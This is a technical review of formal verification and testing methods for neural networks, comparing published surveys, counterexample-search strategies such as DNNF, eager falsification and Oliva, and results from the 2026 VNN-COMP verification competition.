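The survey reimplements the methods in Julia and puts readability ahead of speed, so its timings describe these teaching versions, not the original programs. On a toy network with four hidden neurons, all 16 methods tested proved a simple property. Ten took less than a thousandth of a second, but AI2, an abstract interpretation method, took 250 seconds, probably more because of the code than the method. The survey's version of Reluplex splits a ReLU into cases at the first violation, while the original program tries several repairs first.

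Liu and colleagues measured bounds separately from whole proofs. They took a digit classifier with ten hidden layers of 20 neurons, allowed each pixel to change by 0.004, and compared each method's interval for every neuron with the exact one. Interval arithmetic gave the loosest bounds, in about a ten-thousandth of a second. Linear programs that contain the triangle relaxation of each ReLU gave the tightest, but took 30 seconds. ConvDual, an optimisation method, gave the second-tightest bounds in a thousandth of a second. For a verifier that has to compute bounds in thousands of cases, ConvDual looks far more attractive than the linear programs, although Liu and colleagues tried only this network and one with random weights.

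For whole proofs, they used three digit classifiers with two, four and six hidden layers, 25 images and two values of ε, which made 150 properties. Each method had 2,500 seconds per property. Their versions of Planet, Reluplex and ReluVal, which splits the input region, finished none of the 150. Among the methods that did finish, those that recognised a larger share of the true properties tended to take much longer, and running times varied by several orders of magnitude.

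The comparison is not entirely uniform, because the methods accept different kinds of input region and output condition, and Liu and colleagues had to divide them into six groups. Some methods had to prove that a picture of a 3 scores highest as a 3, while others had to prove only the easier claim that it scores higher as a 3 than as a 4.

They also tried one property of a collision-avoidance network, after fixing three of its five inputs to make the proof easier. Reluplex proved it in 49 minutes. ConvDual, which is incomplete, proved it in less than a millisecond. An incomplete method can prove a property when its bound is tight enough, so it makes sense to try one first. MaxSens, another incomplete method, returned "violated" after 0.4 seconds, although the property holds. Several other methods were still running after 24 hours.

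The rewritten version of ReluVal returned "unknown" on this property. The original did much better on these networks. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) reports that it was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex. The "unknown" is therefore more likely due to the rewritten version than to the method.

### A benchmark in which training decides the ranking

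The survey *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"; Li, Xie and Li, 2020) compared more than 20 methods for verifying robustness or for training networks to be robust. It measured certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and a verifier proves locally robust. Complete verifiers did best on small networks but were too slow on larger ones, where linear relaxation usually did best and most other methods certified almost nothing.

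These rankings depend on how the network was trained. Some training methods keep a particular verifier's bounds tight, so the network may have high certified accuracy with that verifier and low certified accuracy with another. On networks trained with CROWN-IBP, which combines interval bounds with CROWN's linear bounds, those two kinds of bound certified many images and the other methods failed. Low certified accuracy can therefore mean that the network is fragile or that the verifier is wrong for it, and comparing two networks with a single verifier may only show which one suits that verifier better.

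Li and colleagues also ranked published results up to August 2022. The best certified accuracy on handwritten digits was 93 per cent, for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. On small colour photographs it was 40 per cent, for changes of up to 8/255. Other networks kept more than 65 per cent accuracy on such photographs under strong attacks, so the best certified accuracy was well below what attacks suggested was possible.

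For large photographs, only probabilistic verification gave useful results. The claim still covers every input within the set distance, but the procedure has a small chance, such as 0.1 per cent, of certifying an input that is not robust. This differs from certifying that 99.99 per cent of the images in a region keep their label, which allows violations even when the procedure makes no mistake.

The usual probabilistic technique is randomised smoothing. A program makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the network on them and returns the most common label. If one label wins by a wide enough margin, a small change to the input cannot change the result, because the noisy copies of the original and of the changed input largely overlap. The guarantee applies only when the network is used with this noise and voting procedure.

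Smoothing suits the L2 norm, the ordinary straight-line distance, much better than the L∞ norm. For an input of d numbers, a guarantee up to L2 distance r gives a guarantee only up to L∞ distance r/√d. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 numbers, so an L2 distance of 2 becomes an L∞ distance of about 0.005 when brightness runs from 0 to 1. That is little more than one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

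### Other ways to sort the same methods

Li and colleagues first divide methods into complete and incomplete, then into deterministic and probabilistic. They found no method that was both complete and probabilistic. They then sort the methods by network type and technique. This order suits someone choosing a tool, who must first decide what the answer has to guarantee.

Meng and colleagues sort 39 works on robustness by how the property is written, what problem the network is turned into, and how a program solves that problem. Separating the last two is helpful because several solvers can work on the same encoding, and one tool can combine several kinds of reasoning.

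They demonstrate the encodings and several kinds of reasoning on one small network with two inputs and two output scores. They know that the first score is always higher than the second when each input stays between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic puts the first score between 0 and 3 and the second between −0.5 and 0.5. These ranges overlap, so the proof fails. DeepPoly, which keeps linear relations between neurons as CROWN does, proves the property. An example this small shows clearly why a method fails, but not how long the method would take on a real network.

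Urban and Miné cover a wider range of systems, including support vector machines and decision tree ensembles, as well as methods that check training or data preparation. They judge this work against the verification of aircraft software, where an analyser such as Astrée checks programs of a few million lines with very few false alarms. They require every formal method to be sound. If a proof covers only an idealised version of a program, such as one that uses exact real numbers, they expect the tool to state this limit.

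Urban and Miné did not rerun the tools, and the timings they collected from developers are hard to combine. In one comparison, ReluVal outperformed Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, when both used four processor cores, but Marabou did better on average with 64 cores. Both results may be correct, but a user cannot judge from either which tool is faster without knowing what computer was used.

### Two names for the same mistake

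These surveys use "false positive" in opposite senses. Suppose an interval-based verifier fails to prove that y ≤ 2.5 in the two-neuron network. Urban and Miné call this a false positive, as do Meng and colleagues, because the verifier has raised an alarm about a safe network. Li and colleagues call the same failure a false negative, because they count a correct proof of robustness as the positive result.

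The difference matters most for interpreting error rates. "No false positives" means in one convention that a tool never certifies a fragile network (soundness), and in the other that it never raises a false alarm (part of completeness). Liu and colleagues use the same convention as Li and colleagues when they report a "true positive rate", the share of true properties that a method proves.

### Why a neuron count is a poor measure of scale

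The surveys usually measure progress by the number of neurons a verifier can handle. According to Urban and Miné, the first formal verifier for neural networks, by Pulina and Tacchella, handled a network with three hidden neurons. Making its approximation ten times more precise made the encoding a hundred times larger. Li and colleagues report that by 2022 complete verifiers could handle about 100,000 neurons within several minutes if the network had been trained to be easier to verify. Without such training, the limit was about 10,000 neurons in roughly six layers. By then, an incomplete method running on a graphics processor had handled 967,000 neurons.

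Urban and Miné describe two results that show why these counts can be misleading. The running time of MIPVerify, which uses mixed-integer programs, depended much more on the number of ReLUs whose sign was uncertain than on the total number of ReLUs. In tests of another method on large image classifiers, the size of the input region affected performance more than the size of the network did.

The two-neuron network shows the same effect. If x1 stays between 0.3 and 0.7 and x2 between −0.2 and 0.2, both ReLUs are always on, so y equals 2·x1 and a verifier doesn't need to split into cases. Over the whole square, each ReLU can be on or off. A claim that a tool "scales to 100,000 neurons" should therefore come with the value of ε and the training method.

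Faster computers will not remove the trade-off between speed and precision altogether. Li and colleagues cite a theorem that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time verifier can always certify even a fixed fraction of the true safe distance. In practice, they found that complete verification certified distances 1.5 to 5 times as large as the best single-neuron relaxation did.

### Surveys of testing

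*Machine Learning Testing*, by Zhang, Harman and colleagues, is the broadest testing survey and sorts research by the property tested, the component tested, the stage of the testing workflow and the application. Software libraries, one of these components, have become an important target for fuzzing because testers can detect a crash, or a difference between the numbers two versions of a library compute, without knowing the right label for any input.

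Guo and colleagues discuss only coverage-guided testing of trained networks and describe three uses of coverage. A tester can use it to measure how thorough a finished test suite is, to generate new inputs that raise coverage, or to select inputs from a large unlabelled collection. Selection saves money when people have to label each test input by hand. For example, a tester with 100,000 unlabelled photographs and a budget for 1,000 labels could use coverage to choose which photographs to label.

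Guo and colleagues describe their search in much more detail than most of the verification surveys do. They read through four conferences and three journals by hand, found 44 papers, and used those to choose search terms for seven databases. The searches returned 2,920 records, including duplicates. They kept 82 papers after screening and found seven more by following citations, for a total of 89.

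The survey's inclusion rules also shape the result. Papers had to contribute explicitly to coverage-guided techniques, which favors those that propose new criteria over those that find existing criteria useless. Preprints and short papers needed at least ten citations, which works against recent ones. The search ended in April 2025, so it missed the 2026 dispute over Neural Coverage. The number of papers in the survey is therefore evidence of how popular coverage is, not of how well it works.

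### The surveys side by side

The table includes the four surveys that cover both verification and testing. "Reran tools" means that the survey's own team ran the methods.

| Survey | Scope | What counts as verification or testing | How methods are grouped | Reran tools | An obstacle reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues (2018) | autonomous machines with neural networks | proofs, including safety checks during operation | by topic, mostly one paper at a time | no | verifying every part of a machine is unrealistic |
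| Zhang and colleagues (2019) | testing of machine learning | testing: any activity designed to reveal bugs | property, component, workflow, application | no | no oracle for many outputs |
| Huang and colleagues (2018, revised 2020) | 202 papers | verification: provable guarantees, with statistical ones admitted | type of guarantee | no | poor scaling or loose bounds |
| Li and colleagues (2020, updated 2022) | robustness verification and training | verification: a certified lower bound on robustness | completeness, certainty, network type, technique | yes, over 20 methods | scale against tightness |
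| Liu and colleagues (2020) | 18 methods | verification: sound proofs about inputs and outputs | reachability, optimisation, search | yes, in their own versions | completeness against speed |
| Mohseni and colleagues (2021) | 300 papers on machine learning safety | verification: checks against a formal specification | formal, semi-formal, testing | no | the need for a formal specification |
| Urban and Miné (2021) | formal methods for machine learning | verification: sound methods only | completeness, then technique | no | slow complete methods, false alarms from the rest |
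| Meng and colleagues (2022) | 39 works on robustness | verification: mathematical proof or disproof | property, encoding, reasoning | no, one worked example | completeness against scale |
| Wang and colleagues (2024) | over 400 documents on image recognition | verification: formal and statistical methods | formal or statistical | no | real networks rarely meet worst-case robustness |
| Guo and colleagues (2025) | 89 papers on coverage-guided testing | testing: a search for wrong outputs | measuring coverage, generating tests, selecting tests | no | unclear link between coverage and test aims |

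### One method under several labels

Surveys differ in how they classify DLV, a verifier from 2017. DLV replaces the infinitely many inputs around an image with a finite set of points and checks that the network gives them all the same label. It works layer by layer, with constraints that connect the points chosen in one layer to those in the next.

Urban and Miné group DLV with constraint solvers and list it among the complete methods, which they describe as both sound and complete. Meng and colleagues class it as discretisation, a technique that in their view does not guarantee completeness and makes soundness hard to guarantee. Liu and colleagues put it under search with reachability. They consider the original program complete but sound only under an assumption about its search, whereas their own version is sound but incomplete.

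A simplified version of the idea explains the dispute. A program could check the two-neuron network only at the 16 inputs whose coordinates are −0.9, −0.3, 0.3 or 0.9. The largest output among them is 1.8, so the program would accept the false claim "y ≤ 1.99", which makes it unsound. It would still be complete as Liu and colleagues define the word, because any violation it found would be real and it would never answer "unknown". DLV chooses its points more carefully, but its proofs still depend on whether the points represent everything between them. A user should ask about that assumption before relying on any of the three labels.

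Reluplex has just as many labels, but the differences between them matter much less. Urban and Miné call it a constraint solver, Li and colleagues give it its own class as an extension of the simplex method, Liu and colleagues put it under search with optimisation, and Meng and colleagues classify it by its encoding as logical and linear constraints. All four descriptions are accurate, and all four teams regard the method as complete.

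The surveys also disagree about whether Sherlock, which alternates between gradient search and a mixed-integer solver, is complete. Urban and Miné list it as complete, and Liu and colleagues list it as incomplete. This is probably because Sherlock was designed to compute a range of outputs, and a program that does this can stop once the range is accurate to within a small tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01, it would settle "y ≤ 2.5" in the two-neuron network but could leave "y ≤ 2" undecided.

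### Where adversarial attacks belong

Huang and colleagues separate attacks from verification because an attack cannot certify a network. Li and colleagues treat the two as approaching the same number from opposite sides, much as Wang and colleagues do with their upper and lower bounds. Li and colleagues add that an attack that always finds an adversarial example when one exists would be a complete verifier.

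That is true by definition, but it does not help someone whose attack has just failed. To know that an attack finds an adversarial example whenever one exists, they would need a proof that none exists in every case where the attack fails, which is what a verifier provides.

Attacks can still be useful for comparing networks. Li and colleagues found that, for small and medium-sized networks, ranking defences by certified robustness gave the same order as ranking them by robustness to strong attacks. If that carries over to larger networks, an engineer could choose between two defences without proofs. But complete verifiers cannot handle large networks, so nobody can check the agreement there in the same way.

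It seems best to classify each result rather than the program that produced it, so that a successful attack counts as a disproof and an unsuccessful one as a test.

### Whether the oracle or the computing cost is the main obstacle

Li and colleagues call the trade-off between scale and tightness the main obstacle to verifying robustness. The testing surveys focus more on how to tell whether an output is correct. Zhang and colleagues stress the lack of a test oracle, and Guo and colleagues describe correct labels as costly and laborious to obtain.

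A verification survey takes the property as given, so the remaining difficulty is proving it. This assumption is easy to overlook with local robustness, which supplies an oracle (a way to tell whether an output is correct) only for a tiny region around each labelled image. A tester who collects new street scenes can run the network on them with very little computing, but has no such oracle.

Whether specification or computing time is the bigger obstacle therefore depends on the task. For the collision-avoidance networks, engineers could write down what the output should be when another aircraft is far away, but the proofs took hours of computing. For a network that recognises pedestrians, someone would still have to specify what counts as a pedestrian, even if verification were instant.

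Progress on the computing obstacle has also been faster. In little over a decade, complete verifiers went from handling three hidden neurons to about 100,000, though only in networks trained to suit them. The testing surveys report no comparable progress on the oracle. Metamorphic relations and comparisons between networks reduce the need for labels, but each detects only certain kinds of fault.

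### Whether coverage is worth reporting

Liu and colleagues leave test generation out of their survey, and coverage has no role in a proof. Guo and colleagues treat coverage as central to testing but leave open its link to the aims of testing. A tester who reports 95 per cent coverage as evidence of quality is relying on that link.

Coverage should be judged separately for each use. In experiments by Harel-Canada and colleagues and by Piat and colleagues, attacks worked less well when they also had to raise neuron coverage, which is evidence against using it to generate tests. For a finished test suite, low coverage is worth reporting, along with the criterion and its threshold, but high coverage is not evidence that few faults remain.

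The results on generated images do not settle whether coverage helps in selecting inputs for labelling, because these inputs already exist and nobody has to distort them to raise coverage. A fair test would select inputs by coverage and at random, with the same labelling budget for each method, and count the distinct faults that each one finds.

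## Experiments on dividing effort between proofs and counterexamples

A verifier with a time limit has to divide its time between searching for a counterexample and searching for a proof. At most one search can succeed, and which one is unknown in advance. In the two-neuron network, an attack can't find a counterexample to "y ≤ 2.5" because the property is true, and even the tightest bound can't prove "y ≤ 1.99" because it is false.

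### Attack, bound, split

Verifiers usually start with a quick attack, then calculate bounds that are quick to compute, then split the problem into smaller ones until time runs out. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that Konstantin Kaulen entered in the 2026 verification competition, uses only the first two steps. According to Ladner and colleagues, it runs a gradient attack, then CROWN, then the optimised α-CROWN, and stops without an answer if none of them settles the property. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, starts by running the network on a fixed number of sample inputs. If it finds no counterexample, it computes a coarse approximation of the possible outputs, then a finer one, and where possible ends with an exact analysis.

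The attack should go first if it settles more properties per second than the bounds do. Suppose an attack takes *a* seconds per property and finds a counterexample for a share *p* of the properties, while the bounds take *b* seconds and prove a share *q*. Attacking first takes *a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* seconds on average and bounding first takes *b* + (1 − *q*)·*a*, so attacking first is faster if *p*/*a* > *q*/*b*.

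For example, an attack that takes 10 seconds and succeeds on 30 per cent of properties settles 0.03 properties per second. A bound computation that takes one second and proves 20 per cent settles 0.2 per second, so it should run first. The average time per property is then 9 seconds, compared with 10.7 if the attack runs first. If the bound computation took 20 seconds, the attack should run first.

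p and q depend on whether the properties being checked are true. For local robustness, most properties are true when ε is very small and false when it is large, so an order that suits one set of problems can be wrong for the next.

### What a failed attack costs

Das and Mohalik report figures for both outcomes from their falsification program, which uses the property to direct its search. They ran it on the 45 ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, on which Reluplex was first tested, with ten properties and a limit of 60 seconds each. In each round, the program tries 150 inputs, keeps the best few, and narrows the range of an input number to exclude the worse inputs.

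It found a counterexample for every property that the complete verifier nnenum reported as violated, usually much faster. On one network it took half a second, compared with 50 seconds for nnenum and 6 for another verifier, Neurify. But nnenum was faster on two problems, taking 1 second instead of 8 on one of them.

The timings cover only the 43 problems on which the program succeeded in more than 90 of 100 runs. They leave out seven networks that violate property 2 and one that violates property 7, presumably the hardest to falsify. Many of the 43 were also very easy. On 25 of them the program needed fewer than 150 inputs on average, and it chooses the first 150 purely at random. On six, the first input it tried was a counterexample. Much of the speed-up therefore comes from how quickly such a small network runs, and plain random testing would achieve it too.

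The average times for the 43 problems add up to about 42 seconds, but a full run over all 450 combinations of network and property took 4.5 hours. The program spent nearly all of that time on properties for which it found no counterexample or found one only in some runs. Since the slowest of the 43 took 19 seconds on average, a shorter time limit would have saved hours and lost few of these counterexamples, but nobody could have known that before running the experiment.

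### Turning other properties into attack problems

Most adversarial attacks can only look for a change of label, so a verifier can't use them directly on a property such as "y ≤ 1.99". Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer remove this restriction in *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks* by rewriting the network. Their program, DNNF, negates the property and separates the result into the different ways a violation could occur. For each one, it adds a layer before the network and two after it, turning the network into a classifier with the labels "no violation" and "violation".

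In the two-neuron network, the first new layer takes two numbers u1 and u2 between 0 and 1 and stretches them to the allowed square, with x1 = 2·u1 − 1 and x2 = 2·u2 − 1. The layers at the end compute two scores:

score 0 = ReLU(1.99 − y)
score 1 = 0

The program also makes a tiny adjustment because the violation, y > 1.99, is a strict inequality. The label is "no violation" as long as score 0 is the larger score. At the input (0.2, 0), y is 0.4 and score 0 is 1.59. At (1, 1), y is 2, so score 0 drops to 0 and the label changes. An attack on the label is therefore a search for an input that raises y above 1.99. The rewriting does not make this search any easier.

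A property may combine several conditions. DroNet, a network that steers a small drone, takes a camera image and predicts a steering angle and a probability of collision. One property requires the angle to stay within 5 degrees of straight ahead whenever the probability is at most 0.1. The drone could violate this by steering too far left or too far right, so DNNF produces two attack problems. In each, score 0 is the sum of how far the output is from meeting each condition for a violation, and it is zero only when the output meets them all.

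Shriver and colleagues compared six falsifiers (five gradient-based attacks and a fuzzer) with four verifiers, allowing an hour per problem. On ACAS Xu, the falsifiers found three violations that the verifiers missed, but the verifier Neurify was often faster. On two networks for steering a car from camera images, with 50 properties each, the falsifiers found 82 violations and the verifiers found 33, all of which the falsifiers also found.

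All 33 came from Neurify on the smaller network, which has about 10,000 neurons. On the larger one, with about 83,000, Neurify ran out of memory before finding any. The falsifiers' median time rose only slightly, from 20.2 to 20.7 seconds. On DroNet, with more than 475,000 neurons, two of the attacks found violations of all ten properties.

Some of this gap comes from the limits of the verifiers rather than the difficulty of proving properties. The verifiers couldn't run on DroNet because they did not support its structure, Planet crashed on almost a fifth of the problems, and ERAN, as run in this experiment, could only prove properties, not report violations. The experiment also excluded problems known to have no counterexample and counted only the violations found. It is good evidence that attacks find counterexamples on networks too large for those verifiers, but it doesn't measure how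 much time attacks waste when a property holds.

No falsifier was best on every benchmark. The fuzzer found more violations than any other falsifier on ACAS Xu, whose networks have five inputs, but none on the car networks, which have 30,000 inputs. DeepFool, one of the attacks, found 44 violations on the smaller car network and none on the larger. Shriver and colleagues suspect that its default settings are the reason.

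### Checking the likeliest wrong label first

A digit classifier can mislabel an image of a 7 in nine ways, and local robustness holds only if all nine are impossible. *Eager Falsification for Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2021) treats each wrong label as a separate problem and starts with the one most likely to produce a counterexample, since a single counterexample is enough to disprove robustness.

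To choose the order, their program computes bounds on every label's score, subtracts the correct label's lowest possible score from each wrong label's highest, and starts with the largest difference. In one of their examples, the correct label scores between 1 and 14, and the three wrong labels score between 4 and 24, between −11 and 0, and between −4 and 8. The difference is 23 for the first wrong label and 7 for the third, so the program checks the first before the third. It discards the second because that label's highest possible score, 0, is below the correct label's lowest, 1.

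The most likely wrong label depends on both the image and ε. For one image of a "7", the program could rule out every wrong label when ε was 3. The most likely wrong label was "3" when ε was 5 and "9" when ε was 7.

Guo and colleagues added this step to four verifiers and ran them on eight digit classifiers, with 100 images per network and a three-hour limit per run. The largest speed-up they report is 218 times, with DeepZ, an incomplete verifier based on zonotopes. DeepZ took 2,362 seconds on its own and under 11 seconds with the new step. But all 100 images in that run were robust, so there were no counterexamples to find. The speed-up came from discarding labels that the first bounds had already ruled out.

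Neurify provides a fairer test of the ordering because it already discards impossible labels. Its largest gain was 4.55, on a scale where 0 means no change. Gains also shrank as ε grew. For DeepZ on a network with 200 ReLUs, the gain was 5.43 at ε = 1, where it proved 97 of 98 images robust, and 0.01 at ε = 7, where it proved only 13. DeepZ could not confirm violations in the remaining cases, so it could not stop early however well the labels were ordered.

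### Searching suspicious cases first

Once a verifier starts splitting, it can have thousands of open cases and must choose which to examine next. Breadth-first search examines them in the order in which they arose. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, instead give each open case a score for how likely it is to contain a counterexample:

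λ · depth/K + (1 − λ) · m/m_min

Here m is the margin by which the computed bound satisfies the property, and m_min is the most negative margin. For an open case, m is negative. Depth counts the splits that led to the case, K is the number of ReLUs, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Deeper cases score higher because their bounds are tighter, so a bound that still fails is more likely to indicate a real violation.

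Fukuda and colleagues' program, ABONN, uses Monte Carlo tree search, which favours cases with high scores but sometimes tries neglected ones. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, use the same kind of score in a program called Oliva. One version of Oliva always tries the case with the highest score, and the other uses simulated annealing, which makes many random choices at first and fewer over time.

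In a small example from the Oliva paper, the first split leaves two cases with margins of −1.8 and −2. Breadth-first search splits the −1.8 case next and finds no counterexample there. Oliva splits the −2 case instead and finds a counterexample in one of its halves, which saves two bound computations.

Zhang and colleagues tested Oliva on 690 local robustness problems, allowing 1,000 seconds for each. The table shows how many problems each program settled. The first two networks classify handwritten digits and the other three classify small colour photographs.

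| Network | Problems | Breadth-first | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Oliva, highest score | Oliva, annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 512 ReLUs | 100 | 96 | 87 | 99 | 95 | 99 |
| Digits, 1,024 ReLUs | 78 | 65 | 44 | 54 | 67 | 53 |
| Photographs, 3,172 ReLUs | 173 | 42 | 58 | 70 | 154 | 159 |
| Photographs, 6,756 ReLUs | 143 | 33 | 55 | 55 | 92 | 87 |
| Photographs, 6,244 ReLUs | 196 | 40 | 63 | 65 | 131 | 112 |

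ABONN showed the same pattern on 552 problems. It settled 106 problems on one photograph network, where breadth-first search settled 27, but it settled slightly fewer than breadth-first search on both digit networks.

Oliva's headline speed-up of 80 times is an extreme case. The median speed-up was about 2.2 times over all problems and between 1.0 and 1.2 times on the digit networks. One problem took about 50 times as long with Oliva as with breadth-first search.

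The gains were mainly on violated properties. On properties that hold, Oliva took about as long as breadth-first search, as expected, because a proof has to verify every case. ABONN was also faster on some properties that hold. Fukuda and colleagues think the order in which it explored cases may have led the splitting rule to choose better ReLUs.

It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the score. Zhang and colleagues varied λ from 0 to 1 on 25 problems, and the average speed-up stayed between 3.39 and 4.69. With λ at 1, the program picks the deepest case without using the margin, yet it was more than three times as fast as breadth-first search. Much of the gain may therefore come from abandoning breadth-first order, which reaches deep cases late. A comparison with plain depth-first search would help settle this.

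The choice of problems also favours the new programs. Zhang and colleagues kept only problems that needed at least one split. As they describe it, their breadth-first program tests only candidate counterexamples derived from its own bounds, so a gradient attack might have found many of the same violations before any splitting began. The comparison with α,β-CROWN needs caution too, because that tool is built for graphics processors and the experiments ran on a machine with an eight-core processor.

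### Which tools to run, and when to stop

Shriver and colleagues recommend a portfolio, which runs many falsifiers in parallel with verifiers and stops at the first answer. They simulated theirs from separate runs, taking the fastest time for each problem, but on a single machine the programs would have to share the processor.

Splitting the machine between an attack and a proof search still limits the time lost to a wrong guess. If each gets half of the machine and runs at half speed, the verifier takes at most twice as long as it would running only the right one. Agate, a new tool in the 2026 competition, runs an attack and a bounding method with input splitting at the same time. ACT, another entrant, builds on eager falsification and the methods in ABONN and Oliva.

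The Oliva results suggest which tools to combine. The highest-score version left 151 of the 690 problems undecided. Of these, breadth-first search settled 8, the annealing version 11, α,β-CROWN 23 and NeuralSAT 30. Although NeuralSAT settled far fewer problems overall than the annealing version, it was more useful as a second tool, probably because it works differently.

Repeating a randomised search can help in a similar way. On one violated problem, ABONN found no counterexample even when allowed to run past its 1,000-second limit, while repeated runs of the annealing version found one. But five runs can use five times the computing time of one, so a single long run and several short ones should be compared using the same total computing time.

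Verifiers also differ in how much they are tuned. NNV's developers adapt its method to each set of competition problems, while the NeuralSAT team says its tool needs no tuning. Kaulen built SuperSimple partly because advanced verifiers are hard to configure, and he wanted to see how many problems a non-expert could settle with a simple one. Tuning can also make a tool look better than it is. Zhang and colleagues chose λ = 0.5 using problems from the same collection they used to report their results, but the results differed little between settings, which suggests that this overlap had little effect.

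The experiments with splitting all used fixed time limits. At 1,000 seconds each, the 151 problems that Oliva left undecided could have taken up to 42 hours of computing, and the 414 that breadth-first search left undecided up to 115 hours. Stopping early on hopeless problems would save much of that time. The verifier could look for them by checking whether the number of open cases keeps growing while the margins barely improve. But a violated property can look hopeless until the verifier reaches a case that contains a counterexample, so an evaluation of a stopping rule has to count lost answers as well as time saved.

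### Where the two searches help each other

Time spent searching for proofs leaves less processor time for finding counterexamples, and vice versa, but work on one can still help the other.

When a bound fails to prove a property, the input that maximizes the bound may be a counterexample. For the two-neuron network, linear relaxation gives y ≤ x1 + 2, which reaches its maximum of 3 wherever x1 = 1, for example at (1, 0). This bound fails to prove "y ≤ 1.99", but running the network on (1, 0) gives y = 2, so the verifier has found a violation without any splitting. A gradient attack that started at (−0.5, 0) would have found nothing. For "y ≤ 2.5", the same input is a spurious counterexample, but testing it takes only one run of the network.

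Bounds also reduce the area an attack has to search, because no counterexample can exist for a wrong label they have ruled out or in a case they have closed. In eager falsification, the same calculation discards some labels and ranks the rest, so it helps find both proofs and counterexamples.

Information from attacks is useful for proofs too. If an attack has reached y = 2 and the best upper bound on y is 3, further tightening can lower that bound by at most 1.

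A failed attack is weaker evidence, but it still helps in deciding what to do next. Suppose half of a set of properties are violated. If an attack finds counterexamples for 90 per cent of those, only about 9 per cent of the remaining properties are violated, so the verifier should concentrate on proofs. If the attack finds counterexamples for only 20 per cent, about 44 per cent of the remaining properties are violated, and searching suspicious cases first is still worthwhile. The value of an ordering like Oliva's therefore depends on the attack that comes before it, so the two should be tested together.

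## Proofs and counterexamples in the 2026 verification competition

Each of those experiments compared a few tools, usually on problems chosen by the developers of one of them. The yearly verification competition, VNN-COMP, gives a broader view because the organisers run every tool under the same rules. Thirteen tools entered in 2026, and the main part of the competition had 3,373 problems. Ladner and colleagues separately report how many proofs and counterexamples each tool produced on each set of problems.

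### Rules, machines and scores

The organisers call each problem an instance. A benchmark is a group of related instances, such as 200 images for the same two classifiers. Entrants vote on the proposed benchmarks, and those with votes from at least half of the entrants form the regular track, which had 24 benchmarks in 2026. The other six, with 245 instances, formed an extended track. α,β-CROWN won both tracks and settled every instance in the extended track. The counts below come from the regular track.

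Whoever proposes a benchmark also sets the time limit for each instance. These limits should total no more than six hours, though two benchmarks went over. A benchmark with many instances therefore leaves little time for each. The 1,080 instances of safenlp, a benchmark on sentence classifiers, had 20 seconds each, while the 18 instances for a large image classifier had 20 minutes on average.

Teams choose one of three rented Amazon machines that cost the same. Ten tools ran on a machine with 32 virtual processor cores and a graphics card. The other three, including SuperSimple, are listed as using one with 64 cores and no graphics card.

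A proof and a counterexample each earn 10 points, an undecided instance earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. If every wrong answer were detected, guessing "holds" would raise a tool's score on average only if more than 15 in 16 of its guesses were right. Tools get no bonus for answering faster within the time limit.

On each benchmark, the organisers scale the points so that the best tool gets 100, then add up the scaled scores across benchmarks. Each benchmark therefore counts equally, however many instances it has. One instance of cersyve, a benchmark with 12 instances about control systems, counts as much as 90 instances of safenlp. α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 out of 2,400, followed by Vibecheck with 2,279, PyRAT with 1,814 and NeuralSAT with 1,726. SuperSimple came ninth with 665. A team at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

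### Why the largest network is not the hardest

The networks range from about 100 parameters (weights and biases) to 138 million. They include the ACAS Xu networks for collision avoidance, a malware classifier, predictors of how long aircraft parts will last, networks that plan the output of power stations, and several kinds of image classifier.

VGGNet16, a well-known classifier of large photographs, has 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. This does not necessarily show that verification now works at that scale, because some of the properties let only a single pixel vary, while others let all 150,528 numbers in the image vary. Ladner and colleagues do not say how many of the 18 are of each kind, or how large the changes may be.

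A network with few varying inputs behaves much like a small network. In the two-neuron example, fixing x2 at 0 makes both sums equal to x1, so the two ReLUs switch on and off together, leaving two cases to check instead of four. Since α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties, at least one of its proofs covers changes to the whole photograph. The parameter count alone doesn't show that such proofs are routine.

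A network's parameter count can be a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The networks in TLL Verify Bench have up to 67 million parameters, but most of their weights are zero and they have only two inputs. Five tools settled all 32 instances, though one of them, SobolBox, only samples and optimises the network's outputs, so its "holds" answers are not proofs.

One of the smallest networks in the competition was difficult for nearly every tool. It has 275 parameters and six inputs, and its 80 properties concern whether a controller keeps a simulated drone stable. Sixty-eight of the properties hold. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of these, and both proved all 68.

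### Tools differ more in proofs than in counterexamples

α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. SuperSimple, which runs one gradient attack and then computes bounds without splitting, found 1,007 counterexamples but only 544 proofs. It therefore found 85 per cent as many counterexamples as the winner and 27 per cent as many proofs.

SuperSimple has no results on eight of the 24 benchmarks, so its overall percentages for counterexamples and proofs are too low as a measure of its method. On the other 16, it found 93 per cent as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN and 34 per cent as many proofs. It might have finished more proofs within the time limits with a graphics card.

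The counterexample totals depend heavily on safenlp, which supplied 662 of the winner's 1,182. Its two small networks, each with 128 ReLUs, take as input sentences that another program has turned into lists of 30 numbers. One network recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and the other handles medical questions. For each sentence, the proposers generated rewordings and drew the smallest box that contains all of them. The property is that the network gives every point in the box the same label. A counterexample is a point in the box that gets a different label, and it need not correspond to any real sentence.

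SuperSimple found all 662 of these counterexamples. Without safenlp, the gap between its results on counterexamples and on proofs is smaller but still large. On the remaining 15 benchmarks, its share of the winner's counterexamples is 81 per cent, down from 93 per cent with safenlp included, while its share of the winner's proofs barely changes, at 32 per cent.

A similar pattern appears among the nine best-placed tools. The highest number of proofs is 3.6 times the lowest, compared with 1.3 times for counterexamples. Without the safenlp benchmark, the ratios are 4.1 and 2.0. Some of this variation arises because the teams entered different benchmarks. Bright, for example, entered only 11.

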